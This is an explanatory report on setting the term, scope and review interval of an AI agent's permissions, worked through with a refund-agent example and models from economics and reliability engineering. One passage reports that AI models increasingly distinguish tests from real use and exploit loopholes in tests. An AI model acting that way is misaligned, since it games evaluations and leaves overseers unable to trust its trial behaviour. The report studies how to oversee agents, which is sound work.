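# How long an AI agent's permissions should last, and how often to review them, when its competence is learned in use

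## What it means to give an AI agent a permission for a time

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions as well as to produce text. It can look things up, change records, send messages and move money, but somebody has to give it the authority first. That person or organisation, called the principal, gains if the agent does the job well and bears the loss if it does not. The principal usually has to grant the authority before knowing how well the agent will do the job, because the best evidence is its performance on the job itself. This raises the practical questions of how long the authority should last and how often somebody should check on the agent in the meantime.

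Take an online shop that lets an agent approve customers' refunds, about 100 a day. The shop is the principal. (Security engineers use the word more widely. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply it to anything whose authority matters to an action, from the human user down to the agent itself and the software it calls.)

### Permission, scope and term

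In this report, a permission is an agent's standing authority to take certain actions without asking each time. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call this a grant and use "permission" for a single allowed operation.

Scope is which actions the permission covers, and up to what size. The shop's agent may approve refunds up to a set sum, but may not change prices or close accounts. Scope is harder to set for an agent than for older software, which follows steps that programmers fixed in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and halfway through a complaint about a lost parcel, the sensible remedy may turn out to be a replacement rather than a refund. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, leaves open how to hold an agent to the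 least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict at the start what it will need to do.

A permission's term is how long it lasts before it lapses unless the principal renews it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for authorising agents, uses "temporal delegation" for authority with dates attached, which can include a start date as well as an expiry date. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found that some borrow the phone menu of "Always", "Once" and "Never", in which "Once" covers one action and "Always" has no term. A shop with 100 refunds a day probably wants a term between these two. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work and access limited to a single task when the stakes are high.

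A term can also be measured in operations rather than days. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that time limits work poorly for agents that act quickly and suggests capping the number of operations instead. For the shop, a 30-day term and a 3,000-refund cap would end at the same time in an ordinary month. In the month after Christmas, the agent might reach 3,000 refunds sooner, and the cap would then be safer.

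A permission can lapse when its term runs out and nobody renews it, or the principal can revoke it early. The result is the same, but a revocation requires someone to act, while a lapse happens by default. Suppose the manager who set up the refund agent leaves, and the successor has never heard of it. Without a term, the agent would keep approving refunds even if it was doing badly, but with a 90-day term it would stop within 90 days, even if it was doing fine.

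*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) uses the term "residual authority" for consent that outlasts the circumstances that justified it. The researchers worked out how eight production agents handle user consent, then replayed old consents on three agent systems. Authority that users had properly given could still be exploited after the context changed. Matching each consent more finely reduced the exposure but did not eliminate it.

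Revoking a permission also has to do more than block new actions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) asks that revocation cancel the agent's live credentials and stop any pending automated work, while leaving the underlying account open. For the shop, this means that refunds already in the queue stop too, and the customers' accounts stay as they were.

A review is an examination of the agent's work, requiring at least staff time, after which the principal can renew, extend, narrow or end the permission. The review interval is the time between two reviews. Reviews need not coincide with the end of a term. A shop can review monthly under a yearly term. It can also renew every month without checking any refunds, but then the term does little more than keep the shop from forgetting that the agent exists.

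### Why credentials expire much sooner

Much of what engineers have written about time limits for software concerns how long a credential lasts, rather than how long the permission behind it lasts. When an agent contacts the payment system, it presents a credential, typically a token, which is a string of characters that stands for the agent's authority. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), part of the standard that lets one program act on an account without holding its password, therefore recommends tokens that last an hour or less, so that a leaked one soon becomes useless. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the current security rules of a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, gives the same advice for the same reason.

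Tokens are short-lived because they can be stolen. A short token life does nothing about incompetence, because the next token arrives automatically. *Short-lived tokens with Long-lived authorizations* describes how the program also holds a long-lived "refresh" token, which it uses to obtain new short-lived tokens without involving the user again. A refund agent that works round the clock on a 90-day permission, with one-hour tokens, uses 2,160 of them. If it cannot tell a genuine complaint from a fraudulent one, a new token does not help, and cutting the token's life to five minutes would not change the number of bad refunds.

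The principal also cannot make the authority as short as the token. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks, ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. A token bound to one user's short session does not last long enough for that job, so the agent needs lasting authority of its own. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, likewise expects agents to keep working long after the user's first involvement, using refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens.

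*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) separates the term of a permission from the life of the credential used to exercise it. The owner signs a standing delegation that sets the agent's maximum scope and a hard expiry date. The agent cannot act on this delegation directly. Before each round of work, the system uses it to issue a short-lived credential, valid only for that round, and picks up the owner's latest rules. The credential's life is a security setting. The term is set by the delegation's expiry date, weeks or months away, and choosing that date well depends on how good the agent is at the job, which cryptography cannot measure.

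A token's lifetime can affect when a permission actually ends, because cancelling a token already issued can be slow or awkward. A revoked agent may keep acting until its last token expires. With one-hour tokens, that allows about four more refunds. Under the first version of OAuth, whose tokens could last a year or indefinitely, it might have allowed tens of thousands.

### Competence, and why tests leave it uncertain

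Competence is how reliably the agent does the permitted task under real conditions. It is easily confused with the agent's access to tools and its authority to use them, but it is separate from both. Connecting the refund agent to the payment system gives it a tool, which Zhou and Zhang distinguish from the authority to use it. An agent with both can still issue incorrect refunds. Kaul and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent has valid authority to issue refunds up to a threshold. A refund under the threshold passes every access check, but the checks cannot determine whether a manager should have reviewed it first.

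The shop can check which tools the agent has, and it decides what authority to give, but it has to estimate the agent's competence. It should test the agent before putting it to work, though afterwards it will still be unsure how competent the agent is.

Test tasks differ from real ones, and results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky an agent will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evaluation gap". A set of test refunds, for example, contains only the frauds its makers thought of. The report adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence than it looks. Even without these problems, decisions about whether to deploy an agent vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge,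 according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), so two shops could test the same agent in good faith and come to opposite conclusions.

Agents are also inconsistent, and some ways of scoring them hide it. Suppose an agent handles a certain kind of complaint correctly nine times in ten, with each attempt independent of the others. Over five attempts, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 59% chance of succeeding every time. The second figure is much closer to what matters for a shop, which pays out on every refund. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared successive models and found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and barely on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Larger models were often less consistent from run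 to run.

A small test is also likely to miss rare, serious errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes the typical pattern for agents as many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. An agent that makes one serious error in every 2,000 refunds has about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 200 without making any. The shop would need nearly 1,400 test refunds for an even chance of seeing one. And if the agent keeps a memory of past cases, or its supplier replaces the underlying model, it may no longer behave as it did when the shop tested it.

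### The refund agent in numbers

The shop's belief is the probability it assigns to the agent being competent. On the day the permission starts, after whatever testing the shop has done, this belief is 0.5.

The agent saves the shop $100 a day. It makes no serious errors if it is competent, and one every 20 days on average if it is incompetent, which at 100 refunds a day is the one in 2,000 above. Each serious error costs the shop $10,000. Real agents come in more than two grades, and good ones occasionally slip, but using two grades keeps the arithmetic short. We also assume for now that the shop hears about a serious error on the day it happens.

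An incompetent agent makes one serious error every 20 days on average, an arrival rate of 1/20 = 0.05 a day. If errors occur at random at that steady rate, the chance of none in *t* days is e^(−0.05*t*), so the agent has a 61% chance of making no serious errors in its first ten days. Its errors cost an average of 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 a day, which leaves a net loss of $400 a day after the $100 saving. The shop's exposure, the loss it risks while the permission is in force, grows the longer the permission runs unchecked. Over 30 days, an incompetent agent makes 1.5 serious errors on average, at a cost of $15,000.

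As the agent works it builds up a track record, the observed history of its successes and its incidents, where an incident is an observed error serious enough to change the belief. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds: a belief of *p* is odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Then

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if competent ÷ chance of the evidence if incompetent).

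A competent agent is certain to have ten clean days, and an incompetent one has a 61% chance of them. After ten clean days, the odds that the agent is competent are 1 × (1 ÷ 0.61), or about 1.65 to 1, which is a belief of 0.62. An incident drops the belief to zero, because a competent agent never causes one.

Finally, on any day there is a 1% chance that the job ends for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Perhaps the shop closes, or moves to a different payment system. Discounting means counting later gains for less than present ones, and the reason for it here is that the later ones may never come. A dollar due tomorrow counts as 99 cents, and a dollar due in 100 days as 0.99^100, about 37 cents. Over all the days to come, a competent agent's savings add up to

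$100 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = $100 ÷ 0.01 = $10,000.

A single serious error therefore costs as much as a competent agent is expected to save over the whole life of the job. By the same calculation, an incompetent agent that nobody ever stops costs $400 ÷ 0.01 = $40,000.

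## Learning from use and the cost of mistakes

An incompetent refund agent costs the shop $40,000 only if nobody ever stops it. If the shop ends the agent's permission at the first serious error, it loses far less, and if no error comes, it keeps the savings. Letting the agent start work can therefore make sense even when the shop expects to lose money on it in the first few weeks.

### The cut-off belief

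Economists call a choice like this a one-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler can walk away or pull the arm, and only pulling it shows whether the machine pays. The shop faces the same choice when it decides whether to let the agent approve refunds or have staff keep doing it by hand. If we measure the agent's results against the staff's, refusing the permission is worth zero.

As before, *p* is the shop's belief. Write *g* for the $100 daily saving, λ for an incompetent agent's 0.05 serious errors a day, *L* for the $10,000 cost of each, and *r* for the 1% daily chance that the job ends. A shop that thinks only about today expects to gain

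*p* × $100 + (1 − *p*) × ($100 − $500) = $500*p* − $400.

This is positive only if *p* is above 1 − *g*/(λ*L*), which is 0.8 here. At a belief of 0.5, the shop expects to lose $150 on the first day, so it refuses.

Now suppose the shop looks ahead, and plans to end the permission for good at the first incident. If the agent is competent, there never is one, and the permission is worth *g*/*r* = $10,000. If the agent is incompetent, it loses the shop $400 a day on average, but only until the first incident or the end of the job, whichever comes sooner. One or the other arrives at a rate of *r* + λ = 0.06 a day, so the expected loss is $400 ÷ 0.06, or $6,667. The shop should grant the permission if

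*p* · *g*/*r* + (1 − *p*) · (*g* − λ*L*)/(*r* + λ) ≥ 0.

With the shop's figures, this condition becomes $10,000*p* − $6,667(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, which gives a cut-off belief of 0.4, half the cut-off for the shop that ignored learning.

Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, solved this problem for firms trying out a machine that may be prone to costly failures. They proved that if the machine is worth trying at all, the best plan is to use it until the first breakdown and then never again. (They track the probability that the machine is bad, so their cut-off with these figures is 0.6.) They also split the value of trying the machine into the value of committing to it permanently and the value of being able to change back. At a belief of 0.5, committing to the refund agent for the whole life of the job would lose the shop $15,000 on average. Being able to stop at the first incident is worth $16,667,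 which makes the permission worth $1,667 overall. The case for granting it therefore depends entirely on the shop noticing incidents and acting on them. If the shop never learned of serious errors, the cut-off would go back up to 0.8, however long the job lasted.

The cut-off also falls the longer the shop can use what it learns. It is 0.73 for a job that lasts ten days on average, only slightly lower than for a shop that ignores learning, and 0.07 for one that lasts 1,000 days.

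Starting from 0.5, the belief reaches 0.8 after 28 clean days. Until then, the shop expects to lose money each day in exchange for information about the agent. After that, the expected daily return is enough to justify keeping the agent. While the record stays clean, this process gives the shop no reason to stop. In *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey of such models, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out that when the only possible news is bad, the experiment continues until bad news arrives. An expiry date therefore needs another justification, for example that the evidence in a particular job comes from successes.

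A small change in belief around the cut-off reverses the shop's decision, from refusing at 0.39 to granting everything at 0.41. A shop that misjudges its belief slightly will lose little either way, because a permission granted at 0.41 is worth only $167. The loss can be larger when the person deciding doesn't bear all of it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. Their model has no learning over time, but a tiny difference in checking skill can also lead a worker to delegate a task instead of doing it by hand. The worker may gain from the switch while the employer loses.

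The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain small loss with the same average, which many organisations do not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that organisations in high-stakes fields do not delegate based on average beliefs alone, and uses a cautious upper estimate of the AI's error instead. The shop could do something similar, if cruder, by counting every dollar lost to an error as two. The cut-off would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the shop would refuse at a belief of 0.5. If one error could bankrupt the shop, it should not use this formula, because after such an error it would no longer be in business to use what it had learned.

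### A smaller scope makes learning cheaper

The shop can also limit its losses by capping refunds. Suppose the cap reduces the cost of a serious error from $10,000 to $4,000. Staff have to handle the large claims again, so the agent saves only $80 a day. A competent agent is worth $80 ÷ 0.01 = $8,000. An incompetent one loses $200 − $80 = $120 a day, or $120 ÷ 0.06 = $2,000 by the time it is stopped or the job ends. The cut-off falls to $2,000 ÷ $10,000 = 0.2.

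At a belief of 0.5, the capped permission is worth $3,000 and the uncapped one $1,667. With the cap, the shop gives up a fifth of the savings but avoids three-fifths of the cost of each error. It learns just as fast, provided the cap changes the size of the errors but not how often they happen.

The cap need not be permanent. The shop learns equally fast with and without it, so lifting it early gains no information, and the shop can wait until full scope has the higher expected value for the day. That happens when $500*p* − $400 exceeds $200*p* − $120, at a belief of 0.93. A shop starting at 0.5 reaches that belief after 53 clean days. Capping the agent for 53 days and then lifting the cap is worth about $3,490, more than keeping either scope throughout.

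Narrowing an agent's scope can partly substitute for shortening its term. An incompetent agent that does $15,000 of damage in 30 unchecked days at full scope would take 75 days to do the same damage under the cap, so a shop that narrows the scope can grant a longer term. The substitution is only partial because a shorter term doesn't limit the cost of a single error. A shorter term also cuts off evidence about the agent's competence, while a cap limits the damage and lets the evidence accumulate.

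The strength of that evidence depends on whether small refunds are a fair test of large ones. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, separates what a firm learns in full production, which favours deploying at once, from what it learns in a pilot, which favours going in stages. A small pilot can still be valuable if the firm designs it so that the lessons carry over, and a firm that deploys early may learn little of lasting use if the lessons are tied to one brittle set-up. If organised fraudsters bother only with large claims, 53 clean days under the cap are weak evidence about what the agent would do above it. If the cap is so tight that a serious error can't happen, the shop's belief will still be 0.5 a year later.

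Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for limited scope in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, which considers when a principal should delegate decisions to an agent whose judgement and values are both uncertain. They argue that being willing to delegate every decision requires near-perfect alignment between the agent's values and the principal's, but that delegating one kind of decision can be rational even with a significantly misaligned agent, if it is accurate enough or can do things the principal can't. They add that giving an agent more options also changes the problems it faces. For the shop, raising the cap may change which claims come in, as people learn that a machine now approves the large ones.

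### When a permission ends, the evidence stops

In Keller and Rady's model, the belief changes only while somebody is using the machine. Suppose the shop starts at 0.35, just below the cut-off, so it refuses to use the agent. With no clean days to raise it, the belief stays at 0.35 permanently. If the agent is competent, the shop gives up $10,000 without ever finding out.

The same thing can happen after a revocation if competent agents sometimes make serious errors. Suppose a competent agent makes one every 500 days on average and still saves the shop $80 a day after the cost of its errors. If the shop ends every permission at the first incident, about one competent agent in six will lose its permission before the job ends, and the shop will lose about $8,000 in future savings each time. A shop that used Bayes' rule would also consider the agent's record before the incident. An incident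 on day 5 would lower its belief that the agent is competent to 0.05, while one on day 100, after a clean record, would leave that belief at 0.83, high enough to continue.

If the shop keeps an incompetent agent, it finds out in 20 days on average, but if it drops a competent one, it never learns of the mistake. A manager who looks back over several years of such decisions will therefore remember every agent that deserved less trust and none that deserved more, and may conclude that strictness was always the right choice.

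The shop could keep gathering some evidence by letting the agent propose refunds while staff decide. If staff pay a claim the agent would have refused, the shop may later find out that the claim was fraudulent. But it often never learns whether a customer was honest if staff refuse a claim the agent would have paid. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an adviser proposes alternatives to a decision-maker's choices and an outsider tries to judge the decision-maker. It concludes that judging decisions without seeing how the alternatives would have turned out is difficult and sometimes impossible. Its model assumes that results appear immediately, and slower feedback would probably make judging harder.

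Evidence can also come from other users. Keller and Rady give the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787. Their model covers any number of firms trying the same technology. If ten shops used the same refund agent, reported every incident to one another and acted for their common benefit, the cut-off would fall from 0.4 to 0.07, because all ten would learn from an incident at any one of them.

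Shops acting for themselves would not go that far, because each would like the others to do the testing, which Hörner and Skrzypacz describe as free-riding. But each shop also has a reason to test, because if it tries the agent and has no incidents, others may join in and share the risk. On balance, Keller and Rady find, independent firms are willing to experiment when they are more pessimistic about the technology than a lone firm could be, though not as pessimistic as cooperating firms could be. These results assume that the technology is equally good or bad for everyone. If two shops use the same model with different instructions and customers, an incident at one is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform at the other.

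### Is learning a reason to wait?

Economists have had a version of this argument about AI as a whole. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. People become more confident that no disaster is coming with each year that passes without one, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others gradually.

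In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the adopting sectors would then be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology makes output grow at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it makes output grow at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, while a short delay gives up little compared with the gains still to come.

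Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a result closer to the refund shop's. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, sees whether harm appears, and then chooses again. If the planner can reverse the first decision, full adoption at the start is best as long as the probability of harm is no more than (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and δ the weight given to the second period. (The printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the step before it.) For a planner who ignored the second period, the limit would be *b*/*d*. With the refund agent's $100 of benefit and $500 of damage a day, and δ close to 1, the required belief in competence falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. It falls less than in the bandit because the planner has only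 one later period in which to use what was learned.

The two papers differ on whether people have to use a technology to learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. They assume this for simplicity, but think it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls learning that doesn't depend on adoption "lab learning". In his own model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the rate of adoption, so a planner can't learn about harms without some adoption.

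Irreversibility matters as well. Gans works out how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption in each case, where an optimist is a planner who would adopt on present beliefs alone:

| How people learn about harm | If adoption can be reversed | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

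Lab learning alone doesn't justify delay, because if adoption is reversible, an optimist can adopt now and retreat if the lab finds a problem. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay also depends on adoption being hard to reverse. They accept in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Their disagreement with Gans is mostly about facts that differ from one use of AI to another.

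Gans's premise fits the refund agent better, because fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the agent. He expects lab learning to work less well in such cases than for medicines or building codes, where the real world behaves much as the test did. The shop can also end the permission in a day, provided it still has staff who know how to handle refunds. If it has let them go, its situation is closer to the one Acemoglu and Lensman describe, and it should have been slower to widen the agent's scope.

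*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. Going further with a technology teaches people about it but is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting also teaches them something but means forgoing the benefits in the meantime. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which a regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, and proves that this works whatever the firm's preferences or way of learning. With hindsight, it also concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because on Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without a disaster should lower the probability that one is coming only from 20% to about 18%.

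The two sides also differ on the effect of reducing the damage from harm. In Gans's model, where learning requires use and adoption is reversible, reducing the damage weakens the case for adopting early in order to learn, because there is less to gain from finding the harm. For example, the refund cap lowers the value from $16,667 to $5,000 for being able to stop the agent, although it makes the permission as a whole more attractive. When learning happens in the lab and adoption is irreversible, reducing the damage strengthens the case for adopting early.

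Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, which is a problem for the shop whichever kind of learning is right. Suppose each serious error still costs $10,000, but $6,000 of it falls on customers or their banks. A shop that counts only its own $4,000 will grant the full permission at a belief of 0.14, when the right threshold counting everyone's losses is 0.4. One of their remedies is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. A principal could similarly let the agent handle small refunds now and large ones only after a set date.

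### A Bayesian policy for delegation

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a policy that adjusts an AI system's authority from one decision to the next. A firm blends the AI's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated. The weight on the AI's recommendation ranges from 0, where the firm ignores it, to 1, where the firm follows it completely. The policy chooses the weight that gives the best long-run results, after penalties for risk, for departing from the validated method and for intervening.

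This is formally a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions in which the true state is hidden. In Dixon's version the hidden state describes the surroundings, such as the condition of the market, whereas in the bandit it was the agent's competence. The policy tracks the AI's past reliability separately. It also uses the two recommendations, along with the AI's stated confidence and a score called Belief-at-Risk, which is high when the firm is unsure what state it is in, when its beliefs have just shifted sharply and when the likely states are costly.

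Dixon proves that, all else equal, a rise in Belief-at-Risk never increases the AI's authority. The proof requires that the future benefits of delegating do not grow with Belief-at-Risk by enough to offset the penalty. That condition sets aside the value of learning, which was the only reason for granting the refund permission. At a belief of 0.5, the shop is as uncertain as it can be and expects to lose $150 that day, yet letting the agent start is still the better choice. The theorem is a good argument for caution when the firm has little to learn from delegating, but it does not show that caution is right when the firm has more to learn.

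In simulated markets, Dixon compared the policy with five simpler rules, 100 runs at a time. The policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or of high quality. When the AI was persistently poor, the policy came second to a rule that strongly favoured the validated method. But the score measures the same kind of objective that the policy is designed to maximise. On the Sharpe ratio, which measures investment return relative to risk, the policy's average rank was third out of six, level with a rule that relied on the AI when it reported high confidence.

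A larger set of simulations, with 500 runs for each kind of AI, included an AI that fails partway through. On its own, that AI lost 2.5% a year, with a worst fall from a peak of 35%. Under Dixon's policy, the portfolio grew by 5.6% a year with a worst fall of 12.5%. The validated method alone gave similar results, with growth of 5.3% and a worst fall of 11.8%, so most of the protection came from having a sound method to fall back on. With a perfect AI, the policy's caution reduced growth to 6.1% a year, compared with the 8.9% the AI would have achieved alone.

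Dixon also replayed real market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. As the outputs improved from degraded to original, the AI's average weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as the theory predicts, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon meant the replay to test whether authority moves in the right direction, which it did, but a principal would also want results to improve as the AI gains authority.

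A more basic difficulty in applying Dixon's comparison to a refund agent is that every policy in it gets the same evidence, however much authority it gives the AI. That is realistic for market forecasts, which anyone can check the next day whether or not they traded on them. Even when a policy gives the AI no weight, its forecasts can still be checked, and its authority can be restored when they improve. But a refund agent without a permission pays no refunds, so the shop has nothing to check.

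## What a clean record can and cannot show

While the refund agent has had no incidents, the shop has to judge its risk from their absence. Surgeons have the same difficulty with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. It recommends a simple formula, the rule of three, for estimating how high the risk could still be after such a series.

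### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a fraction *q* of its refunds, each independently of the others. The chance of none in *n* refunds is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean refunds. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* refunds would be below 5%.

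At 100 refunds a day, and starting from a belief of 0.5, the shop's position develops like this:

| Clean days | Clean refunds | 95% upper bound on error rate | Belief that the agent is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.95 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.99 |

A clean month therefore does not rule out an incompetent agent's rate of 1 in 2,000, and two clean months only just do. The bound and the belief both involve 95% on day 60, but the two figures mean different things. The bound depends only on the record, while the belief also depends on what the shop thought beforehand. A shop that started with a belief of 0.1 would have reached only 0.69 by then.

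The rule of three ignores prior knowledge, so it can set the upper bound on risk far too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new one, twelve times the old rate, although nobody had reason to expect a risk that high. If doctors initially expect about the old risk, and are 95% sure that the new agent is less than five times as risky, the upper bound after 167 clean cases is 0.11%.

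Winkler and colleagues also object to building caution into an estimate that someone will use to make a decision. If a shop used the 95% upper bound for its agent's error rate but a plain average for its staff's, it could keep giving the job to its staff even if they made more errors. The shop would do better to use its best estimate for both and decide separately how much risk to accept.

No choice of prior helps much with errors that are very rare and very expensive. Suppose a fraud ring tricks an incompetent agent into paying out $500,000 once in every 100,000 refunds, or once every 1,000 days. The average cost is $500 a day, the same as in the running example. Ruling out this flaw by the rule of three takes 300,000 clean refunds, or 3,000 days, but the job lasts only 100 days on average. An agent with the flaw has a 91% chance of getting through a 90-day term without showing it, so a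 clean term raises the shop's belief that the agent is competent only from 0.50 to 0.52.

The shop can't fix this by changing how long the permission lasts, but it can limit the permission's scope. For example, its payment system could refuse to let the agent pay out more than $4,000 in a day. The same flaw would then cost at most $4 a day on average, even if the shop never discovers it. An error that costs ten times as much has to be ten times as rare to do the same average harm, and ruling it out takes ten times as many clean days.

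The *n* in the formula must also count independent trials, a number that published test results often do not give. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times each. If a supplier tells the shop that its agent made "0% serious errors", the shop needs to know how many refunds the supplier tested, how it chose them and what it counted as an error. Zero errors in 50 refunds is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1 in 17.

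### Worst-case forecasts from a weak prior

Bayes' rule normally needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible error rate. The shop's prior, with its two grades of agent, is hard to defend. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can justify, such as a 50% chance that the agent makes no serious errors. It considers every complete prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early form of the method.

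Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers needs only 69 million miles, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than the rule of three requires without any prior.

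Suppose the refund shop is 50% sure that the agent makes no serious errors, and has no idea how high the error rate is otherwise. After 60 clean days, the method again gives a probability of 0.95 that the error rate is no more than 1 in 2,000. In the worst case, all the remaining probability sits just above 1 in 2,000, because a much worse agent would probably have made a serious error already. That is almost exactly the two-grade prior, so for this claim the simplification was already as pessimistic as it could be.

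The worst case is different if the shop wants to know the chance of an incident in the coming weeks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, treat this as the more useful question, since the decision is usually whether to allow another stretch of operation. Let *P* be the prior probability that the agent never makes a serious error, and *x* the chance that an agent which does make them would have come through the record so far without one. If the next stretch is *k* times as long as the record, the chance that it will also be clean is at least the smallest value, over all *x* between 0 and 1, of

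(*P* + (1 − *P*) · *x*^(1+*k*)) ÷ (*P* + (1 − *P*) · *x*).

With *P* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the minimum is 0.83, at *x* = 0.41. After 30 clean days, the chance of an incident in the next 30 is therefore at most 17%. The worst case is an agent that makes a serious error every 34 days on average, because it has a fair chance of getting through the first month without an incident but could still cause one in the second.

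Under the two-grade prior, the same risk is 14%, which is slightly too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that a prior that is the worst case for one question may not be the worst case for another, and that reusing it always errs towards optimism.

Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as the period over which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. For a given prior and confidence level, it is a fixed multiple of the length of the clean record. At 95% confidence, the multiple is about five with a prior of 0.9 but only a fifth with a prior of 0.5. With the lower prior, the shop's 30 clean days would therefore support six more, and 60 would support twelve. Long horizons depend mostly on the prior. To be 95% sure of a mishap-free period a hundred times as long as the record, the assessor has to start with a prior of about 0.95.

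The horizon is an amount of work rather than a length of time. When a manufacturer adds cars to a fleet at a constant rate, a horizon of five times the past mileage lasts only 1.45 times the past period, because more cars are driving. The shop's 3,000 clean refunds support another 600, which would take six ordinary days but perhaps only two in the month after Christmas.

These formulas include some probability that the system never fails. Bishop and colleagues think this plausible for very simple systems but not, in general, for ones that rely on machine learning. A fixed rule that blocks any refund larger than the original payment could well be faultless, but a language model that reads customers' complaints almost certainly isn't. The assessor can instead state a belief that the error rate is below some very low figure. The same results then hold approximately, as long as errors at that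 rate would be unlikely over the period in question. Over longer periods, the method cannot show that the error rate is below that figure. If the shop claims only that a good agent errs at most once in 10,000 refunds, even a million clean refunds will not show, under this method, that the agent does better.

### Why the conditions have to stay the same

All these calculations assume that the chance of an error is the same on every refund, past and future, and that errors are independent. Bishop and colleagues consider this realistic for machines doing a settled job in a controlled place, such as a mine, but not for consumer cars whose makers keep updating them. Even if the car is unchanged, its summer record is a poor guide to winter driving. For the shop, a clean record from a quiet spring is weak evidence about January, when claims include unwanted gifts without receipts. If the agent's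 model changes, the record may no longer be evidence at all.

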